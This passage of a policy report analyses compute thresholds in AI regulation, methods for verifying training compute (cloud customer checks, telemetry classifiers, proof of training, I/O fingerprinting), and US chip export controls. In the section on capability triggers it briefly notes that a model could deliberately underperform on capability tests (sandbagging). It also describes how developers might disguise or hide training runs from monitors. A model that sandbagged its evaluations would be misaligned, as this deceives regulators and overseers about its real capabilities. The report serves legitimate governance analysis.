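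Belfield argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) that a threshold places little burden on the industry, since only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and each does only one or two a year. This was a fair description of a 10^26 threshold in 2025, but if the projections are right, it will no longer be accurate by 2030 unless legislators raise the threshold.

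### How fast a threshold goes out of date

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in predicting text halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with an uncertainty interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 3.5 × 10^25 in a year and 1.3 × 10^25 in two. The requirement would fall tenfold in 27 months, or in 17 or 47 months at the two ends of the interval.

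Executive Order 14110 set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP in October 2023. At the central rate, a model that would have needed that much compute then would need only about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in December 2026, which is below even the EU's threshold. The rate may have changed since 2023, and Erben and colleagues point out that measuring it at the scale of the largest models would be prohibitively expensive.

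Compute requirements can fall much faster in individual cases. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek reported results close to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released seven months earlier, for which Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This gap of more than tenfold is much larger than the eight-month rate would predict. Part of it may come from an error in the GPT-4o figure, which Epoch AI inferred from benchmark scores.

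Developers keep using more compute, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year, while the models just below it become more capable.

### Raising or lowering the line

These two trends call for opposite changes to the threshold, and the right one depends on the threshold's purpose. A regulator that wants to see new capabilities early should raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow. One that wants its rules to cover every model with a certain dangerous capability has to lower the threshold as that capability takes less compute to achieve, and would soon be dealing with hundreds of models.

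Erben and colleagues would use the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models early. They recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. In mid-2025, only two models on Epoch AI's list had estimates above 10^26, though the number has probably grown since. They also discuss setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. With Grok-3 as the largest, the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25, and the example run would have fallen just below it. Under this approach, developers could not be sure in advance which rules would apply to them, and leading companies could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose.

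The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. France and Germany have pushed for a higher one to ease the burden on local companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Both models on Epoch AI's list from the French developer Mistral would fall below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, since they took an estimated 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. In California, the Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year from January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

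If the compute threshold rises, the EU can still designate a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous, but only if someone tests smaller models and tells the Commission what they find.

### Compute spent after the main training run

Most training compute has gone into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then refine the model in post-training, for example through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. DeepSeek spent about 20 percent of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training, according to Erben and colleagues. The state laws explicitly count post-training compute. If the developer in the example ran reinforcement learning on its 20,000 H100s at the same speed for another 107 days, its model would cross 10^26.

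Counting post-training compute does not solve the problem if a little of it can greatly improve a model. One step in the training of Tülu 405B, an open model based on Llama, taught it to prefer better answers to worse ones. The step took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used to train the Llama model, and raised Tülu's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. The gain was modest, but Erben and colleagues warn that similar techniques can greatly improve particular skills, including ones that matter for safety.

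Using more compute at inference can also make a model more capable without changing its weights. The example model needs about 400 billion operations to produce one token, so a 1,000-token answer takes 4 × 10^14 FLOP. If the model reasons for 100,000 tokens and makes a hundred attempts, answering takes 4 × 10^18 FLOP, ten thousand times as much. It may then solve problems it would otherwise fail, but its training compute is still 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

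*Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed existing threshold laws and found none that attaches a duty to inference. It concludes that thresholds remain useful for spotting potentially capable models during training but do not govern what happens afterwards. Erben and colleagues leave inference out because customers decide how much to buy after the model's release. This reasoning is less convincing when a developer runs its own model at huge scale internally. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

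### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows how effective this can be. The researchers started with Qwen2.5-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba trained with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP by the formula above. After extensive reinforcement learning, it scored 47 percent on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students. A separate version, trained instead on 800,000 examples produced mostly with R1, scored 72.6 percent.

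Part of the smaller model's ability comes from the compute used to train the larger one. But if the larger model's compute counted toward the smaller model's total, a great many small models would exceed the threshold. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because an inspector often can't tell which model produced a dataset. One public dataset, UltraFeedback, contains answers from 17 models, many of them closed models whose training compute is secret. New York's original act covered distilled copies of frontier models if the compute for the copy cost more than $5 million, but the amended law has no such clause.

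Distillation mainly spreads abilities that another model already has, so a threshold can still alert a regulator when the first model appears. The regulator may then have little time to act.

### Small models with dangerous uses

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, outperformed every rival method at its task. Training it took less than 10^23 FLOP, which is under a hundredth of the EU's threshold and under a thousandth of the American ones. AlphaFold 2 is a scientific tool, but a specialised model for designing toxins or pathogens might also lead its field with little compute.

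A cluster of 100 H100s running at 35 percent of peak speed would need 33 days to reach 10^23 FLOP. The search methods used to find large data centres would probably miss a site of that size. Lowering the existing thresholds wouldn't bring biological models under the current laws, because the EU's rules apply to general-purpose models and the states' rules apply to models trained on broad data for a wide range of tasks. The revoked executive order came closer to covering them because it set a separate threshold for biological models.

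### Whether the most capable models still need the most compute

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and capability is too uncertain to base regulation on, since small models often outperform larger ones. Erben and colleagues accept that small models catch up. They reply that new capabilities still appear first in the models that use the most compute, and that developers have tended to use efficiency gains to build larger models rather than to save compute.

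Evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports this reply at the level of companies. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had the most compute of any AI developers at the end of 2025, and they had the strongest public models in late 2026. Compute alone was not enough, since Meta had nearly as much as Anthropic and did not keep up. The best Chinese models were only months behind, although Chinese companies owned a small share of the world's AI compute. A regulator watching the largest developers would therefore probably see a new capability first, but might have less than a year before others had it too.

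The reply is weaker for individual models. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable model, because OpenAI had put more effort into post-training. A threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed GPT-5. A company's total compute now seems a better guide to what it can build than the size of any one training run.

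### Capability, spending and company size as triggers

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote for the state's governor, treats every threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what a regulator can measure. It adds that a threshold divides models sharply into two groups, even though risk usually rises gradually. Under SB 53, the state's yearly review of the law's definitions must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

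A trigger based on tested capability would track the danger most closely, but it can't give advance notice because nobody can test a model before training it. Results also vary with the wording of the questions, and a developer could deliberately make a model underperform (known as sandbagging). Capability tests work better as a second stage after a compute threshold, as in SB 53, which requires large developers above its threshold to set out how they will judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

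Spending is easier for the public to understand, and it closely follows compute. Erben and colleagues put the cost of 10^25 FLOP at about $7 million, which implies about $70 million for 10^26. New York's original act required a model to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). A dollar buys more compute each year, so a fixed dollar threshold would rise in FLOP without new legislation, though the compute used in the largest training runs has grown far faster. Accountants would also have to agree on whether to count salaries and failed experiments.

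Annual revenue is the simplest trigger to check and barely depends on how a company trains its models. It also protects small firms from paperwork. But a revenue trigger alone would cover large companies that train no advanced models and miss a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but has nothing to sell yet. The state laws reduce the first problem by imposing the heaviest duties only on companies with both high compute use and high revenue, but the start-up would still face only the lighter duties.

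Combining triggers could also catch capable models that a threshold for single training runs would miss. A law could cover any company that spends heavily on AI research and computing, and require tests of its most capable models however much compute each took to train. This would have covered GPT-5, but a regulator would need reliable information about the company's total spending and its unreleased models.

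### Leaving small-scale computing alone

Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing from compute governance, even though this leaves out small dangerous models. They would also limit compute-based controls to risks that justify intervention before any harm occurs. Courts can compensate the victim of a fraud or a discriminatory lending decision afterwards, and the threat of liability encourages companies to be careful. Liability does not work for a disaster that kills thousands of people or bankrupts the company responsible.

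Extending the rules to small runs would also affect many more people. At $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, a run of 10^23 FLOP costs about $70,000, which a university department could afford. Epoch AI counted at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025. To find every such run, a regulator would have to examine computing at laboratories and small firms, most of which pose no grave risk, and could learn private or commercially sensitive information.

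Small models with dangerous uses therefore need other controls, such as restrictions on particular biological data or checks by companies that make synthetic DNA. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that models that come from smaller companies or are behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

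## Finding out what the chips are used for

Laws with compute thresholds rely on developers' own figures for how much compute they used. According to Ansari, the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to confirm these figures or to find out whether a developer has left out a training run. Reporting costs little, but a developer that wants to avoid an audit can understate its total or report nothing.

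Stronger evidence requires a closer look at the developer's business. The table begins with the least intrusive kind.

| Evidence | What it can show | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own reports | The size of a run, as the developer states it | In use |
| Cloud companies' customer and billing records | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | In business use; mostly a proposal as a check on developers |
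| Power, network and processor readings | Whether chips are training a model | In business use for running data centres; prototypes for regulation |
| Fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a site | Whether declared work accounts for that data | On paper |
| Re-running parts of a declared training run | Whether the run happened as described | Prototypes on small models |
| Snapshots on the chips, with inspections | Whether a company has left out a run | On paper |

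### Cloud companies as intermediaries

Governments require banks to help detect money laundering by establishing who their customers are, keeping records and reporting suspicious payments. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar role for cloud companies. These companies would help protect their customers' models from theft, record how much compute each customer uses, check what customers say about their work, and cut off those who break the rules.

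A cloud company would first list the few configurations it offers that could train a frontier model in a reasonable time. Anyone who wanted to rent one would have to prove their identity and declare what they planned to do with it. The company would then compare readings from the cluster with the declaration. If a customer had declared a chatbot service but the cluster seemed to be training a large model, the company would ask for an explanation and report the customer to the regulator if the answer was unconvincing.

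Know-your-customer checks are the most familiar part of the proposal. Cloud companies already hold names, payment details, internet addresses and sometimes identity documents, but a determined customer can fake much of this. Heim and colleagues therefore propose applying "enhanced due diligence", a practice from banking, to the largest customers. The cloud company would trace the people who ultimately own or control the customer, and might commission an intelligence report on them. This would be too expensive for ordinary accounts, but not for a customer spending tens of millions of dollars. Ansari considers the checks technically simple for a single company but difficult to coordinate across companies, because a customer refused by one provider can try another.

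Most records would stay with the cloud company. It would hand them over in response to a warrant, or when it had reason to suspect a violation. A government could also require a report on every very large training run.

The arrangement works well for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their compute. It is much weaker for Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, whose parent companies own large data centres and would in effect be checking themselves. Epoch AI estimates that those three had about half of the compute that the five leading developers used at the end of 2025. Even a separate cloud company may not be independent, since Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI. Heim and colleagues suggest protection for whistleblowers, rules to keep cloud companies independent of their customers, and direct inspections.

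### What a cloud company can and cannot see

Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud companies and read the privacy policies of several. All cloud companies know which chips a customer has rented and for how many hours, because they bill for them, and customers have almost no way to falsify this information. Cloud companies generally also measure a cluster's power draw and the traffic between its servers to keep it running. Some record how busy each processor and its memory are, which is harder when a customer rents "bare metal", a server without the cloud company's own software on it.

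A cloud company does not normally see its customers' code, training data or settings. Its contracts allow it to inspect them only for maintenance or when the law requires it. It therefore cannot tell whether a customer is training a model on biological data or whether the model has passed a safety test.

Chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours of use, still give a useful upper limit. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 45 days, or 3.89 million seconds. If every chip ran at its peak 16-bit speed throughout, the total would be:

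10,000 × 990 trillion × 3.89 million = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Even at the chip's 8-bit speed, which is twice its 16-bit speed, the customer could not have reached 10^26. The cloud company can rule out a breach of the American threshold from the invoice alone, but not a breach of the European one. If processor readings show that the chips averaged 40 percent of their 16-bit peak, the estimate falls to 1.5 × 10^25, which is still over the European threshold if all the computation went into one model. But the invoice would be the same if the customer had trained twenty small models or answered questions from the public.

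A customer can also rent from several cloud companies, so someone has to combine the companies' records. Heim and colleagues suggest a secure system for sharing them, but warn that competition law may limit what the companies can tell each other about their customers.

### The American attempt to require customer checks

Executive Order 14110 would have put part of this into practice. It directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained models using more than 10^26 operations. The department's January 2024 draft rule went further and would have required American cloud companies, and foreign firms reselling their services, to verify the identity of every foreign customer.

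Critics said that this would do little to stop hackers, would intrude on privacy and would put American companies at a disadvantage. Heim and colleagues wanted to check only customers who use compute on a frontier scale, but to include Americans, since a domestic developer can also build a dangerous model. Covering Americans would have required new legislation, because the draft relied on emergency powers over dealings with foreigners.

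The rule was still a draft when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari treats the order as a working precedent for customer checks. That seems too generous, because nobody found out whether cloud companies could carry out the checks or if the checks would catch anyone. The November 2026 rule on Chinese companies' remote access to chips has since brought back customer checks for a narrower purpose.

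### How training differs from inference

In each training step, the chips compute the model's prediction (the forward pass), calculate how to adjust its weights (the backward pass) and adjust them (the update). Inference uses only the forward pass.

The update is the easiest phase to recognise from outside. During an update, the chips mostly move numbers in and out of memory, so their processors have less to do and their power draw dips briefly. The dip recurs with every update, and a large run may last for weeks.

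Network traffic also differs between training a model and serving users. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange results, which produces heavy, regular traffic between servers and very little with the outside world. A cluster that serves users continually exchanges data with the internet, and its workload rises and falls with demand.

### How accurate classifiers are

Software can learn to recognise these patterns. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that identified AI workloads across ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy. They doubt it would do as well in a commercial data centre, since researchers had run most of the test workloads themselves on a few kinds of hardware.

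*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) covers a wider range of hardware, with 1,404 runs on nine chip models. The researchers recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, once per second. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. It recognised 98.9 percent of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of other work as training. Collecting the readings does not slow the chips down or expose the customer's code.

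Because most customers are not training large models, a 3.1 percent error rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a cloud company monitors 1,000 large customers, of whom 20 are training. The classifier would probably flag all 20, along with about 30 of the others, so three out of five alarms would be false. That share is acceptable if an alarm leads to a polite question, but not if it leads straight to an investigation.

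The classifier also did worse on training that the researchers had deliberately disguised. When it had not seen the hardest types before, its accuracy on them was between 43 and 87 percent. The largest machines tested had only eight chips, so the results are weak evidence of how well the classifier would work on a cluster of 20,000.

A regulator that distrusts the owner of a data centre cannot rely on the readings, because they pass through software that the owner controls and the owner could replace them with false ones. A cloud company checking a tenant does not have this problem, but a regulator checking Google would need protected hardware to report the readings.

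In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 so that they did not have to rely on the owner's software. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. From these recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. They then disguised training in four ways and tested each disguise with a version of the classifier trained on the other three. It caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises and 48 to 88 percent under the fourth. An extra rule raised the last figure to at least 98 percent.

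These are good results for a probe on one chip running models of up to 21 billion parameters. In a real data centre, inspectors would need physical access and probably a permanent presence. Recognising training also does not show how much took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power metering alone only weakly limits hidden computing, but that the limit is much tighter when inspectors can also re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions.

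### Proof of training

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, designed a four-step system to show which training runs a company had carried out and, by elimination, that it had carried out no others. The title refers to a DeepMind language model.

1. At random moments, about once every ten days, each chip saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. It also computes a hash of them, a short code that would change if anyone altered the weights. The company keeps the snapshot, and the chip keeps the hash or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.
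2. For every training run, the company stores a transcript containing the data in the order the model saw it, the settings, and full copies of the model (checkpoints) from various points in the run. It gives inspectors only hashes of this material.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a registry. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. The company has to produce a transcript that accounts for each one.
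4. Inspectors pick a few segments of the transcript, start from the checkpoint at the beginning of each, and repeat the training up to the next checkpoint. The result should match the company's copy closely. They can then read from the transcript how much compute the run used and what data went into it.

Step 4 comes from proof-of-learning, a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 to help developers prove that they had trained a model. Repeating only a few segments takes far less computing than a full repeat, which would use as much as the original run.

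The number of inspections depends on how large a run is compared with everything the company's chips could do. If inspectors want a 90 percent chance of catching a run within a month of its end, Shavit's formula comes to roughly:

inspections per year = 885 × (peak FLOP per day of all the chips) ÷ (FLOP of the run)

A company with 100,000 H100s can do up to 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP per day. Catching a training run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 60 inspections a year, and catching one of 10^25 FLOP would take about 770. Larger runs are easier to catch because they use more chips or run for longer. Strictly, these inspections are guaranteed to catch only runs of at least twice the stated size, because a snapshot from the first half of a run could also come from a smaller, permitted run.

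By the same formula, monitoring the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would take around 150,000 inspections a year to detect runs of 10^25 FLOP, or 15,000 for runs of 10^26. Shavit expects one inspector to manage at least 1,000 chips a year, which implies about 150 inspectors for the smaller runs or 15 for the larger. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021. The number of inspectors needed grows in proportion to the world's stock of chips, which has risen since the end of 2025.

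Technical problems are therefore a bigger obstacle than the number of inspectors. The chips would need secure firmware to save the snapshots, and many older chips cannot support it. Some chips would also have to be exempt, because Shavit knew of no simple way to tell training from work such as climate modelling. The classifiers of 2026 may help tell them apart.

The hardest problem is forgery. When a few segments match, they show that the recorded steps lead from one checkpoint to the next, but not that the transcript is the model's true history. Researchers have already fooled the original proof-of-learning method. A company under inspection would be harder to catch than the cheats that method was meant for, because it knows the real history and might use more compute on a forgery than on the run itself. Shavit left open how to design a check that takes little compute and is provably hard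 to fool. One partial remedy is to make companies commit to their data and settings before training starts, when they cannot yet know what the checkpoints will contain. This does not easily extend to reinforcement learning, where much of the data is generated during the run, and developers now use far more reinforcement learning than they did in 2023.

### Prototypes of re-running

Re-running has since worked on a small scale. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) built a system for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular task). The company records every step and seals the records with hashes. The auditor chooses steps at random only after the records are sealed, then repeats the computation from the last checkpoint before each one.

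In separate tests, the researchers reproduced 2,100 steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Shavit had expected tiny hardware differences to make repeated runs diverge, which would force inspectors to accept approximate matches. Requiring exact matches leaves much less room for cheating, but nobody has shown that it is practical for a frontier run on tens of thousands of chips.

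If an auditor checks ten of 200 steps at random, the chance of picking the only false one is 5 percent. With ten false steps, the chance of picking at least one is 41 percent. Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds by concentrating on steps with unusual readings. This cut audit time by 49 and 67 percent in two tests, but increased it by 38 percent in a third, where the false steps did not stand out.

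*SciCheck* (2026), a similar scheme for scientific research, reduces the storage needed. After each pass through the training data, the scientist publishes a hash of the checkpoints, and a random draw decides which segments of training the verifier will repeat. The scientist can then delete the checkpoints not needed for those segments. This would matter a great deal for a frontier developer, since a single checkpoint of a large model can take up terabytes.

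None of these checks would reveal a training run that a company never declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses also requiring every model in large-scale use to have a declared training history. A secretly trained model would then be hard to sell, though its developer could still use it on a small scale.

### Recording everything that enters and leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes monitoring the data links between a cluster and the outside world instead of the chips. A device on every link would compute hashes of all the traffic and send only the hashes to inspectors, while the company stored the traffic itself. Inspectors could later pick some of the hashes and ask for the original data, which would go to a secure facility. Computers there would repeat the declared work and check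 that it produced the same output.

As with random checks on a chip registry, a small sample would be enough to catch misreporting. If a company had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one false record.

Each side might suspect the other of tampering with a processor inside the device. The design would therefore use optical splitters, which divide a beam of light without electronics, to give both sides a copy of the signals. The company could then confirm that inspectors received only hashes, and the inspectors could confirm that the hashes were correct.

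The device would not stop a company from training a secret model inside the cluster, but it would make the model hard to get out, assuming inspectors also watch the building for hidden cables and people carrying out disks. Cankaya and colleagues have published a specification but have not yet built the device. They estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. They leave the separate problem of repeating the declared work to others.

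### Privacy and trade secrets

All these methods except self-reporting give outsiders information that a developer would rather keep private. The number of chips in a training run and its start date can reveal when a new model is due and how ambitious it is. Competitors want such details. OpenAI, for example, told its investors how much computing capacity it thought Anthropic had. The cloud company may itself be a competitor. Anthropic rents Colossus 1 from xAI, so if xAI kept thorough records of how the chips were used, it would have a detailed account of a rival's work.

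Technical readings can reveal more than their collectors intend. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that other researchers have used physical measurements to reconstruct a model's design, its weights and even users' text. Gargiulo and Kulp's own classifier worked almost as well when they kept only one in 256 of the probe's readings, so a regulator could use a much coarser sensor. That would reduce the risk but might not remove it.

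Attackers also steal data from governments and cloud companies. Heim and colleagues cite a breach at Microsoft in which attackers stole 60,000 emails from the US State Department. A regulator's records of every large training run would attract the same kind of attacker, and one breach would expose data from the whole industry. Foreign customers may also worry about the regulator itself. Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services, and in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to get access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts.

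Aggregate data is often enough for regulators. National totals can show how fast AI computing is growing or whether universities are falling behind. They cannot show that a particular company broke a rule, and in a country with only one large developer, they come close to revealing that developer's own figure. A more useful approach is to leave the details with cloud companies until regulators have a reason to ask for them. Those companies already hold most of the data, so regulators would not be creating a new central target. However, the companies would have to keep the data for longer than billing requires.

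Another approach comes from nuclear arms control, where inspectors may need to confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead without learning how the warhead works. Scientists have developed instruments for this, called "information barriers", that take a detailed measurement but display only a yes or a no. Shavit proposes a similar system for AI training, using a cluster that has no outside connections and that both the company and the inspectors trust. The company would load its data and model, the cluster would repeat the chosen segments of the training run, and inspectors would learn only whether the results matched and whether the run had followed the rules.

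This is the best answer to the trade-secret objection, but also one of the least developed. The cluster would have to reproduce the company's training closely, which probably means using similar chips. Each side would have to believe that the other had not tampered with them, and Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single technique could rule out tampering by a capable state. The cluster would also put the world's most valuable models in one building. Xia and colleagues avoided these problems by letting the auditor see everything, which is reasonable when the auditor works for the customer who supplied the data.

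Confidential computing can also prove some facts about how a chip was used. It keeps code and data encrypted while a protected part of the chip signs a statement about what it ran. A developer could use this to show, without revealing the model, that it had run a safety test. Cloud companies already sell confidential computing as a security feature, but Ansari judged in April 2026 that using it to verify frontier training still needed research.

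Advocates also reply that the rules would apply only to industrial-scale users. A cloud company can identify these users from its invoices, without examining other customers' activity. These users are companies, and privacy laws such as the EU's mainly protect individuals. This largely answers the worry about surveillance of ordinary people, as long as the scope stays narrow. But the scope can easily widen, as it did in the American draft of 2024, which began with frontier AI and hackers and ended up covering every foreign customer.

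Limiting the rules to large companies does not always protect the privacy of those companies' users. Under Cankaya and colleagues' scheme, a company would have to store all the traffic the hashes were computed from for as long as the agreement required, so that it could answer later challenges. For a chatbot service, that traffic is people's conversations, including ones they might otherwise have been able to delete.

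## Withholding compute from countries and companies

A government can rarely inspect a data centre in a rival country, but it can try to stop advanced chips from getting there. The United States does this through export controls, which forbid certain sales unless the seller has a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides on licences.

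### How an export rule works

Since 2023, the main threshold for US export controls on AI chips has been a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, less than a third of an H100's. The controls also cover servers that contain such chips. The US claims authority over chips made in Taiwan through its "foreign direct product rule", which extends American controls to some foreign goods that depend on American technology.

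The rule then names destinations, including Macau and the countries that BIS lists in "Country Group D:5" because they are under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Chinese company could easily get around a list of countries by opening a subsidiary elsewhere, so since November 2023 the licence requirement has also depended on ownership. It covers a firm in Singapore, for example, if the firm's parent is headquartered in Beijing. This was still the case in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

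A chip's intended use can also trigger the licence requirement. Since October 2022, for example, sellers have needed a licence for some less powerful chips if they know the chips will go into a Chinese supercomputer.

BIS can review applications with a presumption of denial, under which nearly all of them fail, or judge each case on its merits and attach conditions.

### From the first controls to licensed sales

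The October 2022 controls covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia could still sell China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended these sales in October 2023 by dropping the test of link speed. In December 2024, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, which limit what China can make as well as what it can buy, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

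The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last week of the Biden administration, would have gone much further. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions and quotas that depended on the destination. It also covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, but that month the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

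In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which calculates as fast as an H100 and has more memory. A month later, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it would judge licence applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, the seller must certify that the exports will not delay American orders, an independent American laboratory must test every shipment, and BIS must receive a list of intended remote users.

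Nvidia passed BIS's draft conditions to two buyers, Alibaba and ByteDance, which suggested edits, according to a congressional summary of testimony reported in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). The Commerce Department replied that agencies routinely discuss conditions with licence applicants. It is unclear whether BIS accepted any of the edits.

By May 2026, BIS had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, but none had shipped (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. If all the approved chips were H200s, they would have supplied about as much compute as Huawei's expected production for 2026.

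### The remote-access rule

The controls kept chips out of China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no chip, software or technology. The rule in force since 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes its main provisions.

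A seller now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if the seller knows that the site gives, or will give, companies from D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP in total. A company counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places, and the rule still applies if the company rents through an intermediary. BIS adds together "linked data centers", meaning separate sites that share workloads as if they were one. It also requires a licence when another customer uses the chips to train or supply models for a restricted company.

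The rule covers chips that are already abroad. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents 5,000 H100s to a Japanese company. When that company leaves, the operator offers 1,000 of the chips, or 15.8 million TPP, to a Chinese developer. BIS treats the new use as a transfer even though no chip has moved or changed owner, so the operator needs a licence. American companies that run data centres abroad are not exempt.

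Sellers can't avoid responsibility by not asking questions, because "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). They have to ask data centres whether any customers have Chinese owners. If a data centre can't or won't give enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a violation unless the seller can resolve the doubt. Sellers must also tell buyers that a later change of use may need a licence. National Law Review (2026) notes that BIS expects sellers to keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers.

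Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. BIS expects about a hundred more licence applications a year and has not said how it will judge them, according to *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

Commercial recommender systems are exempt if the seller reports the arrangement to BIS. They must be designed and used only to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, as the systems of online shops and social media companies do. A system that generates new content does not qualify. The exemption covers a large and mostly ordinary use of AI chips, but it will be hard to check, because a company could use chips to recommend videos and later use the same chips to train a language model.

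A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. BIS sees a high risk that buyers in these countries will pass chips on to China. Subsidiaries of American companies don't need this licence if the seller reports each month what it shipped and to whom. BIS also tightened the checks that chip factories must make on their customers, to stop Chinese designers from using self-certification to order advanced chips.

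Data centres inside the United States are not covered. A Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.

### What 12 million TPP can do

The threshold is low by the standards of frontier AI:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

If those chips ran at 35 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take:

10^25 ÷ (760 × 990 trillion × 0.35) ≈ 38 million seconds, or about 440 days

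Reaching the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP would take twelve years. Training with 8-bit numbers could halve these times. But the same 760 chips would need less than five months, even at 16-bit speed, to match the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek's V3, so a site just below the threshold is still useful for training.

A Chinese developer could try to stay below the threshold by renting 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites. That would work for answering users' questions or running many small experiments. But a single large training run would require the sites to share the work, so BIS would probably count them as linked.

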